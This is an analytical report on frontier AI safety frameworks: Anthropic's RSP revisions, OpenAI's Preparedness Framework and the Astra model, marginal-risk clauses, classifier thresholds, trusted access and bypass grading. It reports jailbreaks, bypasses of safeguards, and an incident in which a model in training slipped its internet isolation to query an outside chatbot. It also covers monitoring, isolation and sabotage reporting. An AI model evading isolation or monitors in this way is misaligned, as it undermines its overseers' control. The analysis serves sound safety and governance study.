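Companies have tried to settle part of the argument over the burden of proof by making if-then commitments before a particular model exists. Under such a commitment, a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy on these commitments in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

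### How an if-then commitment works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the four steps of the process in some detail. The company first names a threat. OpenAI tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly cause it, researchers can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet these conditions. It decided that political persuasion does not, and covers it under other policies.

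OpenAI sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or if it can do all the engineering for a biological weapon through connected equipment without human help.

The third step is to test for the ability. OpenAI can't watch a novice build a weapon, so it runs automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and decides beforehand which scores count as a warning. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker may get around the refusals. METR found that other companies' policies include similar plans to avoid underestimating their models. If the scores are hard to interpret, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group,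 a committee of company leaders, can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats any result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may later learn to get more out of it.

Finally, the company applies the matching safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High for weapons or cyberattacks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. The UK government described much the same sequence in its 2023 guide, including being ready to pause.

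### Why it appealed to both sides

People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on how likely the danger is, because it requires safeguards only if the danger arises. Suppose testing costs $20 million a year for three years, and safeguards would cost $1 billion if a model crossed the threshold in that time. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of this expects the commitment to cost $80 million ($60 million + 2% × $1 billion). Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects it to cost $860 million, but also expects to need the safeguards. Installing them immediately would cost $1 billion in either case.

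Anthropic tied safeguards to measured capability partly to divide their burden fairly. It also wanted a firm requirement that would make its own staff build safeguards faster, and it wanted competitors and lawmakers to copy the approach. It expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the policy had sped up its own work and influenced competitors and laws, but had done little to create agreement about the risks.

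Supporters with such different estimates still have to agree on where to set the threshold and what to do when a test result is unclear. The early frameworks left much of that decision-making for later.

### The first RSP and its revisions

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards those models would need. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

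The first version also called for tests every three months, with a buffer so that training could continue safely between tests. After a year, Anthropic reported that one round of tests had been three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic's methods did not allow it to predict confidently whether training would remain safe until the next test. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

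On May 14, 2025, eight days before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. The revision may have been minor, as Anthropic said, but it is hard to hold a company to a requirement it can edit just before the requirement takes effect.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

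Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons for it, apart from the incentive problem discussed below:

- The thresholds were ambiguous, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its own models gave it a weak case for asking others to adopt safeguards.
- One company could not meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.
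- Governments had moved slowly, and competitors would not necessarily pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The second reason is strongest for protection against the most capable states, which RAND had called impossible at the time, and weaker for requirements that Anthropic could meet but would find expensive. The third reason depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether it is.

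The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models seemed close to crossing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced it with a much higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

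Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, without waiting to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders therefore got much of the information that the old rule was meant to produce, but they no longer had the company's promise to produce it whenever a model crossed the threshold.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

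Anthropic also rewrote the policy because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, the pressure Karnofsky described.

To see how strong the incentive can be, suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its tests leave a 50% chance that its new model has crossed the threshold. If the company declares that it has, a pause follows that costs $3 billion. If the model has crossed the threshold and the company releases it anyway, there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs society $1 trillion and bankrupts the company.

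| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pause | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected loss from release | 50% × 1% × $50 billion = $250 million | 50% × 1% × $1 trillion = $5 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Pause |

Better tests would not change the company's choice. Even if it knew that the model had crossed the capability threshold, its expected loss from release would be only $500 million, while a pause would cost $3 billion. Because a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the pause would be worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 6%.

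The company would behave differently if declaring the threshold crossed meant installing a $200 million classifier that removed 90% of the risk. Even with the evidence evenly balanced, the classifier would save the company an expected $225 million, so the declaration would be worth its cost. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It applied the affordable ASL-3 safeguards on ambiguous evidence and gave up the higher levels before reaching them.

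The incentive also makes a company's denials less informative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company would deny a crossing only 10% of the time, a denial lowers that chance to about 6% (0.04 / 0.64). If it would deny a crossing 75% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to 33% (0.3 / 0.9).

The strongest argument for version 3.0 is that a company has less reason to deny that its model is dangerous if it no longer has to pause. Version 3.0 gets more honest reports by giving up a promise that might not have been kept, but those reports protect people only if somebody acts on them.

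### What replaced the promise to pause

The new RSP separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The policy now only recommends that the industry protect model weights from state attackers and provide a "strong argument" that a highly capable model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

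Two kinds of document partly replace the old commitments. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists goals it calls ambitious but achievable. It grades its own progress publicly but doesn't promise to meet them. In a Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic could therefore publish a finding that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model.

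By July 2026, Anthropic had made three smaller revisions. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, dated May 26, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

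Two weeks after that last change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the threshold for new weapons. The new version of the threshold may well describe the danger better, and the timing does not show that Anthropic changed it to let the model through. But to find out whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, an outsider has to compare both versions with test results that Anthropic itself chose and interpreted.

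### The three frameworks side by side

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and all three companies have since revised theirs. The table describes version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model with wide access; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |
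| Thresholds | A described ability for each threat | Two per threat: High and Critical | "Critical capability levels", with tests meant to give early warning |
| Required safeguards | ASL-3 or better for weapons; published details of abilities and monitoring for sabotage; roadmap goals for AI research | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, or a halt | Security matched to the level reached; a safety case before general release |
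| Who decides | The company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing compliance; the board and the Trust approve some reports | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | An internal governance body reviews the safety case |
| What a rival's conduct changes | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Google may adopt some measures only if others do |

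The threats covered by companies' policies differ more than one might expect, given how similar their models are. Anthropic's earlier policy said it was assessing cyber operations as an ability. Version 3.0 dropped the reference without explanation, and Anthropic's summaries of later revisions do not mention restoring it. Yet within months, hacking had become the danger that caused Anthropic the most trouble. The company voluntarily blocks much of it on its Fable models and can loosen those blocks without breaking any if-then commitment.

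Anthropic and OpenAI also have legal duties, which they cover in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, has hacking abilities at the Critical level of the company's framework. OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026).

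OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools. Overall, OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

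On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it announced the launch two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

This is some evidence against the worry that a company will never admit to crossing a threshold when doing so would set it back. OpenAI admitted it, and accepted delays while it was still unsure whether it had crossed the threshold. But by the time of the formal declaration, most of the delay was over and the company no longer faced a long halt. The breach of Hugging Face in July had given it a separate reason to slow down. Nobody can tell how much of the pause it would have accepted because of the framework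 alone.

OpenAI also did not follow the simplest reading of its own framework, which calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the requirement applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that the Critical threshold was crossed, as one could argue, the company could keep working for as long as its tests were inconclusive, which is when a precaution matters most.

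In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the company was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its jailbreak tests for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not use the 2025 text to judge whether that was enough, because it set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Astra also has classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed.

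### Reviews before staff use and before release

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in commitments that apply mainly at release, because the model responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In November, OpenAI described reviews that apply earlier.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Before each move to a new stage, the model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

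In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave as intended, so it isolates the model from the internet and monitors it. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation offers little protection. Before staff can use it this way, the model must pass tests of whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad intentions. It also gets the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse as the public version. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, reviews the monitoring alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

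OpenAI had seen by then that isolation could fail too. On September 20, a model in training sent a question to an outside chatbot by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

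If a review happens at every stage, whether or not anyone has declared a threshold crossed, a developer has less incentive to deny crossing one. But it has a similar incentive to judge the evidence good enough, because a failed review also causes delay. The Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions and a board committee oversees them, but both are part of OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes starting even earlier, by requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would partly address the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin with a finished model. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are a goal rather than a current requirement.

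### Marginal-risk clauses

All three frameworks make some safeguards depend on what competitors do. A marginal-risk clause creates the strongest dependence, because it lets a developer relax its safeguards when attackers can switch to a rival's model that has similar abilities but lacks those safeguards.

Under its clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

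Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception to its promise to pause only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the promise was therefore always conditional, though the condition was in a footnote. In version 3.0, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic bases a decision partly on marginal risk.

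These clauses can let the total risk grow through steps that each look small. Imagine five companies with equally capable models. With safeguards on all five, there is a 0.2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. One company drops its safeguards, attackers move to its model, and the chance rises to 1%. The second company now calculates that dropping its own would add only 0.2 points, since most attackers already have what they need. If all four remaining companies reason this way, the results are:

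| Companies without safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.2 points |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.2 points |

The chance of an attack is now nine times what it was at the start, and four of the five companies can each truthfully say they added only 0.2 points.

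An increase of 0.2 percentage points in the annual probability of an attack may still be worth preventing. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, a safeguard that prevents this increase saves an expected $2 billion a year, so a company that drops it to save its users $1 billion makes society worse off.

If the other four companies relax their safeguards, the first company's failure also becomes harder to repair. A government can bring the risk back to 0.2% by dealing with the first company alone while the others keep their safeguards, but once all five have relaxed them, dealing with one achieves little because attackers can use the other companies' models.

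OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. A public announcement would let others object, and the company would have to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival, though very weak safeguards would be enough if the rival blocks nothing. The condition on overall risk is much more useful if OpenAI counts all the risk that companies have added since the first one dropped its safeguards than if it counts only the risk from its own change. OpenAI does not specify which it would count.

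A version of the clause works in the other direction. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. If several companies made that promise, one company's improvement could spread to the rest. The promise would not lead companies to adopt safeguards so expensive that none of them wants to go first.

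### Thresholds without a tolerable risk

The frameworks describe the abilities that call for stronger safeguards, but they generally do not state how much risk the company would accept or how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's 2025 framework, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be.

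The objection matters in practice. Suppose a model's safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. A company that tolerates 0.5% can release the model, but one that tolerates 0.01% cannot. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and either company could say it had met that requirement.

A developer can state a limit even if nobody can measure a chance that small, because the limit is a choice about how much danger to impose on other people. Critics can then argue that the limit is too high, or that the evidence comes nowhere near showing that a model meets it. Developers can fairly object that a precise limit would only invite them to produce a precise-looking estimate below it, but that is a better reason to distrust the estimate than to leave the limit unstated.

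SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, found this gap in almost every framework. In December 2025 it published scores for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the twelve companies' best practices would have scored 52%. Besides numerical limits on risk, the frameworks generally lacked clear thresholds for pausing development and a systematic search for unknown dangers.

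The scores came out before Anthropic's rewrite. They grade documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well for a promise it later broke. Their validity also depends on how well the practices of older industries suit AI, where engineers have much less experience of how systems fail. The 52% figure does not depend much on that question, though. It means companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying practices that a competitor has already accepted.

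### Broken promises and self-grading

Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as soon as it might have had to keep it. Williams and Freund share part of this concern. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, which gave Anthropic a reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have been costly to the company. They doubt that people would be as alarmed if Anthropic judged the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report but released the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

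Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favorably, because they compared it with what Anthropic would realistically have done. The company could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. It could also drop the promise and explain why. They prefer this last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

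This argument depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a leading company will sometimes stop important work voluntarily. But one lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, and OpenAI could see how to end them. Anthropic expected that its higher levels might require a pause of years. A promise to stop until somebody invents a solution therefore looks much less believable than a promise to stop for a few weeks while engineers fix a known problem.

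Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that were within its power, such as minimum staff or spending for its roadmap goals. They argue that if the company believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation. Anthropic has since drafted its federal bill.

Self-grading remains a problem even with more openness, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Under version 3.0, it had to get outside review only if a model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the public report was significantly redacted. Version 3.2 lets the Trust ask for a review in other cases, but does not require it to.

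In November 2026, OpenAI began placing outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they examine how its models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement includes rules on talking to employees, settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Assessors on site can learn things that would not be in a published report, including whether staff felt pressure to pass a model. But OpenAI set up the arrangement itself, and under its 2025 framework its leadership makes the final decision on a release.

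## Designing safeguards that block less

A capability threshold can determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but how many harmless requests those safeguards block depends on how well the developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and on what it does when it isn't sure.

### Where to put the cut-off

A classifier typically scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful and blocks those that score above a cut-off. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

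Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 9 or 10 harmful requests (10 × 95%) and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 1%). It classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, but only about one in 1,050 blocked requests is harmful.

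The trade gets worse as the developer becomes stricter. The table shows what the same classifier might do at three cut-offs, with invented but plausible rates:

| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful stopped, out of 10 | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 |

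Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one blocks 6,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops (9,000 / 1.5). Moving from the middle one to the low one blocks 100,000 more for each (40,000 / 0.4). If a wrongly blocked request costs its user $1 on average, the move to the low cut-off is worthwhile only if a harmful request that gets through causes more than $100,000 of expected damage. Help with a biological weapon might well cause that much, but help with a clumsy phishing email probably wouldn't. A developer therefore has reason to use different cut-offs for different subjects.

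A developer has to guess at some of these numbers. It can count the requests it blocks and have people review a sample, but it can't know how many harmful requests it receives without finding the ones its classifier missed.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false positives. Suppose it runs only on the requests that the first classifier flagged, and blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless requests blocked then falls from 10,000 to about 500 (10,000 × 5%). The two checks together still stop about 9 harmful requests (9.5 × 95%), so about one in 56 blocked requests is harmful.

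This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless request if the first check flagged it. That is optimistic if both checks react to the same alarming words. If the second check also flagged half of the harmless requests that the first flagged, 5,000 would stay blocked. The mistakes overlap less when the two checks use different information, as with Fable 5.1, where a probe reads the model's internal activity and a separate classifier then examines the conversation.

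The second check also raises the miss rate from 5% to almost 10% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), because a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. An attacker who tries 20 phrasings of a request, each with the same independent chance of success, would get at least one answer 64% of the time against one check and 87% of the time against two. But 20 suspicious requests from one account are much easier to notice than one, so a developer who tracks repeated attempts can close the account well before the twentieth.

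### The safety margin

False positives are already common, and a developer that uses a safety margin deliberately creates more of them. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Besides catching harmful requests that look innocent, the margin limits the damage when someone gets around the safeguard. Most jailbreaks unblock only one specific behavior. If a classifier blocks only dangerous requests, any successful jailbreak unlocks something dangerous, but if it also blocks a wide band of harmless requests, a weak jailbreak may unlock only those. For example, a user might trick the model into looking for a software flaw that ordinary scanning tools already find. The user gains nothing from this and would need a much better jailbreak to get a working exploit.

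The margin does not protect against a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June, though it thinks that probably no model can ever be completely resistant to jailbreaks.

A wide margin also makes it harder to tell whether a safeguard has failed, because more harmless answers count as bypasses. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to the June export controls only produced answers within the margin, but officials treated it as a failure of the safeguard itself. A developer can reduce this problem by saying in advance which blocked requests it considers dangerous.

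### Written rules

Anthropic did this for hacking in July, when it published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. The rules sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
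| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Allow |

Detailed rules reduce false positives because the developer can train the classifier on examples of what to allow as well as what to block. The August revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards used this method. But a classifier may not learn the rules perfectly. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said Fable 5 was rerouting incident-response work, which belongs in the benign category.

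Attackers can also use published rules to learn which harmless work to imitate. Some rules need constant updating. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in July belongs in the high-risk category, but once several rival models can find it, Anthropic's reasoning supports letting defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it.

Anthropic cannot write rules that separate legitimate from malicious requests in the high-risk category, because a request doesn't reliably show who is asking or who authorized them. A security firm that has a bank's permission to break into its network may type exactly what a thief would type.

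### Answering with a weaker model or checking later

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm from each false positive, but not the number of false positives. It also gives up some protection, since attackers get the weaker model's answer too. The developer can adjust this tradeoff by choosing a different fallback model for each subject. When Anthropic ran benchmarks on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 usually took over the blocked cybersecurity tasks, while the newer Claude Opus 5 took over those in biology.

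A developer can also let a model answer a doubtful request and investigate afterwards. Anthropic included offline monitoring of this kind in its ASL-3 safeguards. Such monitoring can compare weeks of conversations to find patterns that no single request reveals, and it blocks nobody until the developer has found something suspicious.

A developer that monitors accounts instead of blocking requests gives up the chance to prevent the first harmful answer. That may be acceptable for a hacking campaign that takes hundreds of requests, because closing the account after the tenth request still prevents most of the harm. It is much less acceptable if one answer supplies the missing step in making a pathogen. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what people ask.

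### Releasing in stages

A developer can block less for a few users by making everyone else wait. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to organizations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The developers have since fixed both flaws.

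The head start is short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Finding a flaw also protects no one until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the bottleneck. If partners find flaws faster than they can fix them, the pace of repairs limits how much a longer head start helps.

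A staged release also lets the developer learn from early use, but mostly about legitimate use, because early users such as a bank's security team are unlikely to try what a criminal would. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2 when it looked for misuse while only smaller versions were public. Meanwhile, organizations outside the first group, including small ones that can least afford to hire experts, go without the model's help.

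### Trusted access

Trusted access requires checking who users are and why they want the model, which gives the developer information that their requests don't contain. Suppose one in 100,000 requests from the public is harmful, but only one in 10 million from vetted users. The single classifier in the earlier example would then block about 105,000 harmless requests from vetted users for every harmful one it stopped, a hundred times as many as for the public. A cut-off that makes sense for the public would therefore be far too strict for vetted users.

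#### Cybersecurity

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations at the start, and to about 150 more in over 15 countries in June. It chose organizations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group included power, water and healthcare organizations, which also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

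Vetted security teams outside Glasswing could join a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, the company combined the two programs and let security teams apply for one of three tiers, as described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three include Claude Mythos 5.1. They differ in who can join and what work they allow, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026):

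| Tier | Who can join | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Red Team | Organizations only | Also authorized penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Specialized | A small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | The fewest restrictions |

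Anthropic vets members of the Specialized tier together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members are moving into it.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic considers the totals an undercount because they come from a survey of a limited number of partners. The totals are good evidence that vetted users do valuable work with the model, but they don't show how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with Opus, or how many they have fixed.

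Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted roughly 200 organizations, at most about one in a thousand of those.

OpenAI began a comparable program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. In April, OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The program reaches many more people than Glasswing did, but OpenAI learns less about what someone intends to do from an identity check than it would from reviewing their organization and its work.

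#### Biology

Biologists have waited longer for access with tailored safeguards. In late August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. The program gives life-science professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and drug development, and keeps the model's other safeguards in place. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it planned to open the program to more scientists but didn't say how many had joined. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations through both verification programs.

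Vetting is also harder in biology. A penetration tester can show written permission from the owner of a system, and a security researcher can point to flaws that software companies have confirmed. A biologist can show an employer and a list of publications, but a virus has no owner who can give permission to experiment on it. Working at a reputable laboratory is better evidence of competence than of good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although some scientists dispute the evidence.

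### Grading a bypass

Someone will eventually get around almost any safeguard, and the developer then has to decide how strongly to react. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed grading bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards by four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
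- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In the fuller draft that Anthropic published in July, reviewers score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero, whatever the other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

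Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but one that gets a model to find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

The scale could have clarified the argument over Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do what the bypass allowed, the bypass added no capability and belonged at level 0. Officials who believed the bypass had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities would have put it near the top. The two sides could then have tested their disagreement by giving the same tasks to other models.

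The scale has the same weakness as marginal-risk clauses because its main criterion depends on what else is available. If careless companies release stronger models, the same bypass gets a lower score even though attackers can do more harm than before. For the most severe class of bypass, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. But the drafts don't set a level at which a developer should withdraw a model, which is the issue Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

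The scale would need changes before anyone used it for biology. A hacking technique that works on only one target usually does limited damage, so it makes sense for breadth to raise the score. But a biological bypass that worked for only one pathogen could still be catastrophic. The July draft lets reviewers raise the level in such cases, but then the result depends on their judgment rather than on the scores.

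### Objections to vetting

Vetting tends to favor large institutions. Glasswing favored them by design, because Anthropic looked for organizations whose failure would affect the most people. The October program partly addresses this by letting individual researchers and open-source maintainers apply for the Defense tier. But a researcher needs a record of reported flaws, which is harder to build without the best tools, and a penetration tester who works alone cannot join the Red Team tier.

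It also favors some countries. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of American organizations and said it was working with the US government to admit others. People in other countries still benefit when an American company fixes a flaw in a common operating system, but those fixes don't help a country whose tax office or hospitals run on locally written software. As long as one government helps decide who may use the strongest models, other countries have to rely on its goodwill, and nobody has proposed a convincing remedy.

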